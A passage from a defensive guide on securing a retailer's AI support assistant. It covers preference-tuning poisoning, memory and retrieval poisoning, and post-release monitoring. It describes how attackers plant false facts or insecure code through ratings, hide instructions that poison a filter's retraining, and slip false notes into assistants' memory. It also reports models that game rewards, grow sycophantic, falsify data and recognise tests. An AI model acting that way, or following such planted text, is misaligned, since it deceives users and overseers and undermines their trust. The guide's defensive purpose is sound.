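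The thresholds are judgements. Elcock and colleagues used the same 5-point margin. The retailer should treat an inconclusive result as a failure until testing with more questions gives a clear answer. It should always compare safety scores with those of the original parent as well as the last release, because four releases that each lose 4 points lose 16 in total.

A five-point limit would be far too loose for advice about a hob that smells of gas, so those questions need a stricter one. A model that gives 50 safe answers in a row could still have a failure rate near 6%. With 300 safe answers in a row, that figure falls to about 1%.

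The head of security should approve releases, since the head of customer service will usually want the new version out. An exception needs a written reason, a limit on what the assistant may do in the meantime, and an expiry date, perhaps 30 days later. Nobody should be able to waive a confirmed trigger, a failed file check or a dangerous answer. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated AI red team (a group that attacks a system to find its faults) or a certification body for critical systems. A small retailer could hire outsiders for the two-day audit.

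Some changes after release call for the whole gate again, and others for only part of it:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New fine-tuning, preference tuning, adapter or base model | All of them |
| Conversion of the weights to a smaller format | All except the audit |
| New standing instructions or filters | Ordinary, safety and danger questions |
| Edit to a policy document | Questions that the document answers |
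| Customers start using the assistant for something new | Ordinary and safety questions, after staff write new ones for that use |

If the retailer only calls a supplier's model, it can run the tests that only require sending requests to the model, and should repeat them for every new version. It can ask the supplier for the results of a trigger scan and an audit. If the supplier won't provide them, the head of security has to decide whether the assistant should handle refunds or safety questions.

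## Training on user feedback without letting users rewrite the model

Suppose the retailer's assistant has passed its release gate, and a customer presses the thumbs-up button under a helpful answer. The software logs the rating, but it affects the deployed model only if the retailer later selects it for preference tuning and releases the tuned model. The retailer can block a bad rating at logging, selection or release.

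### From the button to the weights

The log should record the conversation, the answer, the rating, the account, the time and the version of the model that wrote the answer. Without the account, staff can't remove one person's ratings later.

Most people never rate anything, so a few people supply most of the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that learned from the hearts users could attach to a chatbot's answers. About 0.1% of messages received a heart, but the team raised that share to 10% in its training set of a million examples. Each answer with a heart then counted about 110 times as much, relative to an answer without one, as it did in the raw traffic. An attacker who gives every answer a heart also leaves about a thousand times as many hearts per message as the average user.

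Meta's engineers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart. They then tuned three versions of a chat model, giving this reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three also used two reward models trained on experts' judgements, with a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users, the version with a weight of 0.1 for hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with 0.3 received 28% more. Helpfulness fell more at 0.3 than at 0.1, while safety scores fell by a similar amount at both weights.

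Collecting users' reactions to a model, retraining it, testing it and releasing the new version can take less than a day. The coding-tool company Cursor releases new versions of its Composer model this way as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. In an A/B test, the retrained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%.

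### What preference tuning optimizes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method that needs no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers to the same question, and Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, give its objective as

L = −mean of log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

Training makes L as small as possible. The terms are:

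- x is the customer's question, y₁ is the answer that the rater preferred and y₂ is the other answer.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy made before tuning. Their ratio shows how far tuning has raised or lowered that answer's probability.
- β sets how strongly the objective holds the model to the frozen copy.
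- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Before tuning, both ratios are 1, so a pair contributes 0.69 to the average. If β is 0.1 and tuning doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the contribution falls to 0.63. If a hostile rater had marked the worse answer as the better one, the same change in probabilities would raise the contribution to 0.76, and training would push the model toward the worse answer. The formula has no term for who left the rating or whether the preferred answer was correct.

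DPO needs pairs of answers, but customers usually see and rate only one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a related method, works directly on single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### When honest ratings do harm

Customers can damage a model without meaning to. A customer who wants to adjust the gas valve on a hob may give a thumbs-down when the assistant tells him to call an engineer. Han and colleagues found at Meta that the reward model sometimes penalized correct refusals because users rarely gave them heart reactions. Filtering the training examples helped only slightly, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counter this. When the team optimized too strongly for hearts, the model started ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

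Cursor's model exploited two flaws in its reward. The training program originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues caught the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and then changed the reward.

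A reward's side effects can outlast the feature it was meant for. In 2026, OpenAI found that a reward connected with an optional "Nerdy" personality had led its models to mention goblins increasingly often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. This reward did not come from users' ratings, but ratings can leave traces in later training data in the same way.

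### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of harm from feedback is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

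OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says the ratings probably increased the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

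OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May listed user ratings as one of several changes that may have contributed. Neither describes an experiment that removed only the ratings signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy the signal caused.

The update did well on OpenAI's pre-release tests, including tests of the model's behaviour. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but hadn't added a test for it to the release process. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that the company's published rules for its models already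 included "don't be sycophantic".

OpenAI trusted the good numbers over the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn. The retailer could avoid this by also tracking something its customers' ratings can't influence, such as whether the assistant's refund advice matched the policy.

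The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old version back first, and the company planned to finish restoring it for paying users on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

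Afterwards, OpenAI promised to let faults in behaviour block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a version before release
- announce even small updates and list their known limitations

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced more test sets of this kind, including one for emotional reliance on the model.

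### Planting facts and insecure code through ratings

Attackers can use ratings to teach a model something specific. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, July 2025, later revised) tested what one user could do with only prompts and ratings. The experiments tuned Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, mainly with KTO.

The team first estimated an upper limit on the attack's effect by giving the attacker direct access to the training data. They wrote false statements about invented animals and marked them as good answers. These made up 200 of the 2,000 training examples. The tuned model then gave the planted claim a higher probability than a normal answer on 97% of questions in one test and 93% in another. These figures apply to an attack by a dishonest employee or data supplier, since a customer can't write the assistant's answers.

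A customer does have indirect control, however. The attacker can choose prompts to which the model sometimes gives the desired answer, and then reward that answer. The results for this ordinary user were weaker but still substantial:

| What the attacker tried to plant | Poisoned ratings | Ordinary ratings | Planted answer preferred | Without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 200 | 1,800 | 51% to 65% | 5% |
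| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 85% | 27% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 73% | 32% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 53% | 0% to 3% |

The false news included stories about a cancelled iPhone and a one-day stock market crash. The insecure code skipped a check that protects data from interception. Scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed at about 60%.

The attack would be less effective in practice than the table suggests, because most of these tests had the model choose between two answers. When the researchers asked open questions about the false facts, the attack mostly failed. With DPO instead of KTO, the measured effect was 11% at most. Zephyr's developers had also already trained it on the dataset that supplied the ordinary ratings, so it had little left to learn from them. New ratings from real customers might counteract the attack better.

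Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred ratings are enough to shift a model towards insecure code, but the coding test in the table used 2,000. The smaller number better fits their results on false facts.

### Whether an attacker could supply that many ratings

Poisoned ratings made up 9% to 40% of the data in those tests. An ordinary user of a very large product could hardly reach that share, since 10% of a dataset like Meta's would be 100,000 ratings. But if the retailer collects 2,000 ratings a quarter, one determined person could leave 200, or 10%, over a weekend.

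The evidence on smaller shares is mixed. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor needed about 5% of the preference data. But *SAFER* (2025) describes reversing between 0.5% and 5% of the preference labels used to train reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, which badly damaged the models' judgement of safety while largely preserving their judgement of ordinary chat. Unlike a customer, however, the attacker had access to the dataset and chose which labels to reverse by examining a reward model's internal features. *Optimus* (2025) cites earlier work in which toxic conversations making up 1% of the training set were enough to make a chatbot toxic, and lists learning from recent users as one way such conversations can enter the training set.

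The overall share of hostile ratings can be misleading. Suppose a large builder has a million ratings, of which 500 (0.05%) are hostile. If all 500 concern a discontinued gas hob, and honest customers have left only 20 ratings about it, then 96% of the ratings on that subject are hostile. The model may still answer correctly, because honest ratings about other hobs also influence it, but it has almost no honest feedback about this one.

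A simple defence is to use at most five ratings from each account in each round of training. The 20 honest ratings came from 20 different customers, so the cap removes none of them. Its effect on the attacker depends on how many accounts the attacker has:

| Attacker's accounts | Hostile ratings that remain | Share of ratings about the hob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 5 | 25 | 56% |
| 20 | 100 | 83% |
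| 100 | 500 | 96% |

The cap raises the number of accounts an attacker needs to supply all 500 ratings from one to 100, but five accounts can still submit more ratings than the honest customers. If the builder accepted only one rating per account on each subject, the attacker would need 21 accounts for a majority. On a popular subject with 50,000 honest ratings, the five-rating cap would force the attacker to use more than 10,000 accounts. The cap therefore gives the least protection on subjects with few honest ratings, which need it most.

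### Safety filters that learn from attacks

Some builders also retrain their filters on the attacks they observe. When a message gets past the filter and makes the model misbehave, a language model writes variations of it, and engineers train the filter to recognize them all. This lets the filter adapt quickly, but it means attackers write part of its training data.

In June 2026, Huang, Chang and colleagues reported a way to abuse this process in *Rapid Poison*. Anthropic uses the process among its safeguards. The researchers' attack messages contained hidden instructions that made the model writing the variations produce misleading training examples. They tested the attack by retraining Llama Guard 4, an open filter model with 12 billion weights, on 6,000 examples. The writing model turned each attack message into about three examples, so 18 messages were enough to poison about 1% of the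 data. Before publishing, the researchers told the developers they thought might be affected.

In one version of the attack, the filter began to block harmless messages about a subject the attacker had chosen. Across five academic subjects, it wrongly blocked an average of 77.8% of questions on the target subject but only 4.7% of questions on others. If someone did this to the retailer's filter, customers who mentioned one brand of kettle might get no answer while everyone else noticed nothing. In another version, the filter missed up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a theme the attacker had chosen.

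The researchers tried two defences. A language model that inspected each captured attack before the rewriting stage missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It was worse at cleaning poisoned attacks. Of those it correctly flagged, it deleted the whole text in 35% and left traces of the hidden instructions in 56%. Builders should therefore discard flagged messages instead of trying to repair them.

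The other defence was to write the variations with a model that Meta had trained to ignore injected instructions. In the test on legal questions, this cut wrongful blocking from 98% to zero. But the attacks used fixed wording, and Huang and colleagues expect an attacker who adapts to this defence to do better. The retailer should also test every retrained filter on harmless questions from each product category, since blocking one brand could barely change the overall false-alarm rate.

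### Controls on ratings and what they cost

None of the studies above measured how well caps or account checks work, so the case for them rests on arithmetic like that in the hob example. The retailer could combine six controls:

| Control | What the retailer does | Main cost | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Uses at most five ratings per account in each round | Loses feedback from its most active customers | Attackers with many accounts |
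| Account check | Uses ratings only from accounts with a completed order | Loses the views of people who haven't bought yet | Attackers who place cheap orders or take over real accounts |
| Quarantine | Holds ratings for two weeks before training | Slower improvement | Ratings that look normal for two weeks |
| Per-subject audit | Counts ratings and accounts separately for each subject | Staff time, and false alarms on small subjects | Attacks spread thinly over many subjects |
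| Trusted comparison | Has staff rate a sample without seeing the customers' ratings | Labour from people who know the right answers | Subjects that the sample misses |
| Staged release | Gives the new model to 1% of customers first | A delay, and two versions to run | Faults in rare subjects, or faults that customers like |

A quarantine gives staff time to notice a burst of ratings from new accounts. It would work poorly for Cursor, whose engineers want each model to learn from reactions to its own answers. After a two-week quarantine, many newer versions would have replaced the one that users rated. For its autocomplete model, Cursor takes only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. Cursor reports that users accepted suggestions from a model trained this way 28% more often, so a long quarantine could mean giving up a real improvement. A retailer that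 retrains every quarter would lose very little by waiting two weeks.

For the audit, a program can sort ratings by subject and flag any subject rated by only a few accounts or whose ratings have suddenly reversed. Staff can then rate 30 of the flagged answers in about an hour, at two minutes each. If they disagree with most of the ratings about the gas hob, they should leave that subject out of the training data. Disagreement doesn't prove an attack, because customers may dislike a correct answer, but that is also a good reason not to train on their ratings about gas safety.

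Developers can also train on trusted ratings, as Meta did with expert judgements, but the ratings help only if they carry enough weight. OpenAI's main reward signal had restrained sycophancy, but the other changes weakened its influence.

Yang and colleagues propose another defence that doesn't need to identify the hostile ratings. In the simple models they analyze, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a pair always shifts the gradient by the same amount:

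s = β‖v‖

Here v is the difference between the numerical descriptions of the two answers, and ‖v‖ is its length. The builder can calculate s for every pair before training, and swapping the answers doesn't change it. The builder then removes the K pairs with the highest s, or gives them less weight, where K is the largest number of hostile swaps it expects.

Setting K = 500 would remove only 0.05% of a million pairs. But those pairs contrast the two answers most sharply, so they may be among the most useful. Yang and colleagues found that removing pairs helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the high-scoring ones. Hostile ratings on other pairs stay in the data. Most of their experiments used these simple models, and their tests on small neural networks were only preliminary.

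Staged release is better at finding common faults than rare ones. If 520 in every million conversations are about the gas hob, a trial with 10,000 conversations will include about five of them. Staff should therefore write their own questions about every subject the audit flagged and put them to the new model before any customer uses it.

A builder as small as the retailer is probably safer not training on ratings directly. Staff can use thumbs-down ratings to find bad answers, write correct ones from the returns policy and manuals, and fine-tune the model on those. An attacker could then waste the staff's time but couldn't choose what the model learns. Writing 300 corrected answers a quarter would take about 50 hours at ten minutes each. The retailer would also learn less about its customers' tastes, such as whether they find the assistant too chatty.

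## Protecting the memory and document stores a product reads from

Even if the retailer never trains on its customers' ratings, its assistant can adapt to each customer through the notes in its memory. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends keeping recent facts and preferences outside the model because staff can correct or delete a note without retraining. But a new note or document can also change the assistant's answers without going through any of the release tests.

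### How a false note reaches a later answer

Suppose a customer pastes in a web article about limescale and asks for a summary. One sentence in the article claims that the reader prefers blue kettles. When the conversation ends, the software has a model save anything worth remembering. The model saves "Customer prefers blue kettles", with nothing to show that the claim came from the article and not from her. Three weeks later, she asks which kettle suits hard water. The software searches its notes on her, finds this one and gives it to the model, which recommends a blue kettle.

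Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which an assistant comes to write a note:

- Someone, or some document, tells it to remember something.
- Its standing instructions tell it to save whatever seems relevant.
- The software summarizes a conversation that has ended or grown too long.
- The assistant turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

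An attacker can exploit all four. A false procedure can do the most harm, because the assistant follows its steps directly.

For a planted note to change an answer, three things have to happen:

P(changed answer) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(used | retrieved)

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid false notes about users in news articles, legal filings and other documents, then measured how often the notes were stored, retrieved and acted on. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the notes about a user's preferences or beliefs. When a later question was related to the note, a separate model that selected memories retrieved it 92% of the time, and GPT-5.5 then acted on it 54% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about a 50% chance that GPT-5.5 acts on a hidden note when a later question is related to it. When the question was unrelated, the separate model retrieved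 the note only 6% of the time and GPT-5.5 never used it. A tester who chats about other subjects is therefore unlikely to notice anything.

### How a false document reaches an answer

Now suppose a manufacturer uploads a leaflet to the retailer's supplier portal, and the leaflet wrongly gives a returns period of 90 days. The software splits the text into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a customer asks how long she has to return a toaster, the software converts her question too and compares it with the passages:

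similarity(q, d) = q · d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q and d are the embeddings of the question and the passage, and a result near 1 means they are close in meaning. The model receives the most similar passages, perhaps the top five. If the leaflet is among them, the model may receive two returns periods and use the wrong one. If the leaflet pushes the real policy into sixth place, the model receives only the wrong period. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) examines this displacement, which can make an answer wrong even if the document that causes it contains no instructions to the model.

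A store can also contain a backdoor, and *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, describes attacks of this kind.

The damage depends on which store the false entry is in:

| Store | Who can get a false entry in | Whom it reaches | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's memory | Anyone whose text she shows the assistant | That customer | Until someone deletes it or it expires |
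| Memory shared by a business customer's staff | Anyone whose text any of them shows it | The whole organisation | The same, but colleagues' sessions may create copies |
| The retailer's document store | Staff, and any suppliers or reviewers whose text it includes | Everyone whose question retrieves it | Until someone removes it from the search index |

### How often poisoning works

Recent studies have measured the effect of a single planted entry. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) planted one document for each test question in large collections of encyclopedia and web passages. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) sent AI office assistants a hostile email or calendar invitation, such as one claiming that a colleague's address had changed. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems by adding hostile text to one item that an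 agent read, then having the agent continue with ordinary tasks.

| Study | What the store held | What the attacker planted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian | 361,000 passages | One document per question | The model endorsed 57.5% of the false answers |
| Qian | 8.8 million passages | One document per question | The model endorsed 54.8% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Ordinary notes about a user | One note on a preference or belief | It changed 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model |
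| Torres and colleagues | Five days of office email and meetings | One message | Agents stored about 98% and acted on about 60% |
| Yang and colleagues | Nothing at the start | One piece of text | It affected 8% to 21% of later tasks, or 9% to 46% after automated rewording |
| Yang and colleagues | About 50 ordinary conversations | One piece of text | It affected 0% to 5% of later tasks, which were more varied |

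An older paper, PoisonedRAG (2024), reported a much higher success rate for attacks on document stores, 97% with five planted documents per question, but it counted any answer that contained the planted text as a success. Qian repeated the attack with one document, had GPT-4 judge whether the answer endorsed the false claim, and got 48.2%. Qian's own attack was strong partly because it used full access to the retrieval model, and the main tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is now a very old model.

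Evidence conflicts on whether a larger store is safer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a test in which attacks succeeded less often as a store grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. But in Qian's test, attacks succeeded at almost the same rate in a store 24 times larger. A likely explanation is that a planted document competes mainly with good passages on the same subject. If so, adding 10,000 washing-machine manuals would do little to protect an answer about toasters.

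Memory seems to benefit more from a long history of ordinary conversations. Fifty earlier conversations lowered the attack's success rate on all five systems that Yang and colleagues tested. The rate fell to zero on Letta, but on Memora the planted text still caused at least one hostile action in 45% of runs. Without that history, the effect of the planted text faded over later tasks on every system except Letta, which always keeps a core set of notes in the model's context. On Letta, the text still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

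How easily an assistant's memory can be poisoned also depends on how freely the assistant saves and recalls notes. Dash and colleagues compared two agents running on the same model. HERMES saves notes readily and loads them at the start of every session, while OpenClaw saves fewer and searches them only when it decides to. HERMES's approach makes it better at long tasks but also easier to poison. Across the attacks tested, a planted note was stored and later affected behaviour in about 43% of cases on HERMES and 5% on OpenClaw.

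Memory attacks also work on commercial products. Pulipaka and colleagues took attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments and tried 25 on each of the public ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved 24 of the false notes, and Kimi saved 22. Businesses are already attempting something similar. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 prompts from 31 companies written to make assistants remember the company as a trusted source. Many were hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked, and says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

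### Memory that makes an assistant too agreeable

Accurate notes can also do harm. Suppose a customer complains that repair engineers overcharge, and the assistant saves his opinion. Months later, he asks whether he can adjust the gas valve on his hob himself. The note may lead the assistant to soften its advice to call an engineer. If he replies approvingly, the next summary may record that he likes to do his own gas repairs, and the advice may soften further. Screening for hostile text won't catch this problem, because each note fairly records what he said.

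Pulipaka and colleagues cite earlier studies in which memories made assistants more sycophantic or influenced unrelated conversations. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is weak evidence about the effects of memory, because OpenAI changed the model's memory and training rewards at the same time.

The retailer can run its own controlled test. Staff write 200 questions with known answers and ask the assistant each one three times: with an empty memory, with a note that the customer believes the right answer, and with a note that the customer believes a wrong one. If the assistant endorses the wrong answer 5% of the time with an empty memory and 12% with the mistaken note, the note has raised the rate by 7 percentage points. The test should include some accounts with several months of invented notes, because a gradual effect may not appear after one note.

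The simplest remedy is to store facts, such as which hob the user owns, and leave out opinions. The assistant will then annoy a user who dislikes engineers by continuing to suggest them. For questions about gas or electricity, the software can ignore everything in the user's notes except the hob's model number.

### Deciding what may enter

The safest rule for memory is to save only what the customer typed, and nothing from a web page, email or file. This would block most of the attacks above, because those attackers reached the assistant only through outside material. But a customer could no longer forward an email and ask the assistant to remember its delivery date. The rule also fails against "Summarize with AI" links, which put the advertiser's words into the customer's message box, so the software should treat pre-filled text as outside material.

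Asking the customer to confirm a note helps only if she sees its exact wording. In one attack that Dash and colleagues tested, a hidden instruction took effect when the user gave an ordinary reply such as "yes". The attack stored a false note in 68% of trials on OpenClaw and 76% on HERMES.

Telling the model to be careful is easier but less dependable. Pulipaka and colleagues marked outside material as untrusted and told the models not to save notes from it. GPT-5.5 then stored 4.6% of the false preferences and beliefs, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still stored 78.8%. More carefully optimized instructions cut the rate on Kimi-K2.6 to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack. With these instructions, the models still saved notes that users asked for directly.

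Detectors, like the data filters, struggle with plausible text. The best one Dash and colleagues tried caught 84% of attacks with obvious commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or procedures. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless examples. *MemPoison* (2026) also reports that defences applied when a note is written lose much of their effectiveness against less direct attacks.

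A source label lets the software judge where a note came from as well as what it says. Torres and colleagues have a model score each proposed note from 0 to 1 on four scales, and one version of their defence then calculates

U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t(1 − o)

Here u is the note's usefulness and r is its reliability. t is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a plain fact. o runs from 1 for the user's own statement down to 0.2 for an untrusted email and 0 for an unknown source. The software saves the note if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. It rejects an instruction in an untrusted email, because V is 0.8. But a false change of address in the same email, which the researchers themselves give as an example of an attack, has a V of only 0.08. If the model rates that note as essential, U is at least 0.6 and the software saves it.

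The strictest version of Torres and colleagues' defence also checks whether a note could redirect messages, and a separate screen checks notes again when they are retrieved. They report that the defence greatly reduces the attack's success and keeps the agents useful.

For the document store, the retailer can keep the returns policy in one collection and leaflets and reviews in another, and answer questions about refunds only from the first. The assistant loses little useful information this way, because leaflets and reviews shouldn't determine the refund period. Other defences can help when the assistant does need outside documents. Qian tested reranking, which scores the retrieved passages a second time, and passage isolation, which has the model consider each passage separately before combining the results. Combining such defences cut the attack's success rate from 57.5% to 25.6%, but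 answers took six times as long.

### Limiting what stored text can do

Some false entries will get in, so the retailer also has to limit their effects. A note might change the assistant's tone or the order in which it lists products, but it should never authorize a refund, change a delivery address or let someone skip an identity check. The software can enforce this by taking the address from the order system and the refund period from the policy, rather than from the notes. The drawback is that a customer who told the assistant about her new address must also change it in her account.

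Different customers' notes also need strict separation. The database should select one customer's notes before the similarity search, because a model that receives everyone's notes may use the wrong ones despite its instructions. However, this prevents a couple with two accounts from sharing the assistant's notes about their kitchen. A business that wants shared memory could let staff read it freely but have one person approve new entries, though approval would delay those entries.

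Expiry limits how long a poisoned note can do harm if nobody detects it, but different kinds of notes need different expiry periods. A delivery preference is probably stale after 90 days, while a dishwasher's model number stays useful for years. The period should start from the customer's original statement, because if each rewrite restarted it, a note that the assistant rewrites at every visit would never expire.

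Customers can catch errors that no program would recognize. Microsoft's Copilot lets people view and delete saved memories or turn memory off, although Microsoft acknowledges that users may not suspect a problem or know how to check. The retailer could show the note under the recommendation it influenced, with a line such as "Based on your preference for blue kettles" and a delete button. Too many of these lines would clutter the chat, and customers would stop reading them.

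### Deleting an entry and its copies

Deleting the original entry is often not enough, because an agent that acts on a false note may describe what it did in a new note, which then supports the first. After Yang and colleagues refined the planted text, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved it, depending on the memory system, included a copy written later. Their software leaves retrieved notes out of the record it saves after each session, which prevents direct copying, but the agent's own actions and answers can still pass on the false claim.

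The retailer should therefore give every note an identifier and record which older notes and documents were in the model's context when it wrote the new one. The new note should inherit the least trusted label among them. Otherwise, a claim from an untrusted web page could reappear a week later labelled as the assistant's own experience. Over time, however, one doubtful page can lower the trust labels of many harmless notes.

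To remove the blue-kettle note, staff would follow these steps:

1. Save a copy where the assistant can't reach it, for the investigation.
2. Delete the note, everything derived from it, and any summaries or cached answers that include it.
3. Search the customer's remaining notes by wording and by meaning.
4. Ask the hard-water question again, several times and in different words, and check both the retrieved notes and the answers.
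5. Repeat the check after the next restore from a backup, which could bring the note back.

The same steps work for a document, except that staff must also remove its passages from the search index. Some derived notes will contain useful facts, such as the hardness of the customer's water, which she may have to supply again. If the retailer has fine-tuned the model on her conversations, these steps will not undo what the model learned from them.

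## What to monitor after release: safety, security and ethics

The retailer has to keep measuring the assistant while customers use it, because notes and documents can change the assistant after its release tests. Even if the product never changed, the retailer would need to do this because release tests miss faults that appear only in real use.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Customers ask things that testers didn't think of. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that real questions often differ dramatically from those in academic test sets, and that people keep changing how they ask as they get used to a model. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) gives an example from a pilot in which outside researchers studied Claude users' conversations. The researchers first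 tried their method on a public set of conversations, which contained more casual and creative chat than Claude's traffic. Some of the questions they used to classify conversations worked well on the public set but put Claude users' conversations into misleading categories.

A model can also pass a test many times and then fail it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran one simulated research task 10,000 times and that the model falsified data in 17 runs. A tester who ran the task 100 times would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data.

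Some models can distinguish tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model tested had the highest score. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the scores don't show whether a model would make this distinction unprompted or act on it.

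In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated, unprompted, in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo therefore regarded the low rates of misbehaviour as weak evidence about the model. A model may also notice that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined.

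A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing models' awareness of tests increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced such behaviour. But when OpenAI excluded every task in which Astra or its predecessor mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. Awareness could also make a model look worse than it is. Astra attacked forbidden targets in some simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute, and the institute doesn't yet know to what extent this was because the model suspected the targets were fake.

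The retailer can make its tests more realistic by using past customers' questions with the personal details removed. OpenAI did something similar with its employees' coding tasks, and Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of them, far less often than with Apollo. The figure was 0.76% in the original traffic, though that traffic came from several different models. Realistic tests reduce the problem, but they can't include questions customers haven't asked yet.

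### The six categories in NIST AI 800-4

The most systematic survey of this work is NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues. They held three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten US federal agencies. They also started with 23 papers and followed citations and participants' suggestions until they had 87. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. This produced six categories of monitoring, shown here with examples from the retailer:

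- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended, such as quoting the right refund period.
- **Operational:** whether the service stays available, including the search of the document store.
- **Human factors:** how people and the system affect each other, such as whether customers understand the answers.
- **Security:** whether the system is open to attack or misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws, standards and the company's own rules.
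- **Large-scale impacts:** wider effects on people, such as customers attempting more repairs that they should leave to an engineer.

Remarks about human factors made up a larger share of the workshop material than of the literature, which focused more on security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers have neglected human factors. The categories are most useful as a checklist, since an engineering team without one will probably monitor response times but forget to check whether users understand the responses.

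The report doesn't give specific numbers for builders to use. Participants complained that no trusted standards exist, and NIST's announcement of the findings, *New Report*, lists how often to monitor as an open question. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues advise setting each product's thresholds according to its risks.

### A monitoring plan for the support assistant

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week. The thresholds below are judgements, and the retailer should revise them after a few months of use.

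| Purpose | Signal | Data source | Act when | How often | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Refund answers that contradict the policy | 500 random refund conversations | More than 1% are wrong | Weekly | Head of customer service |
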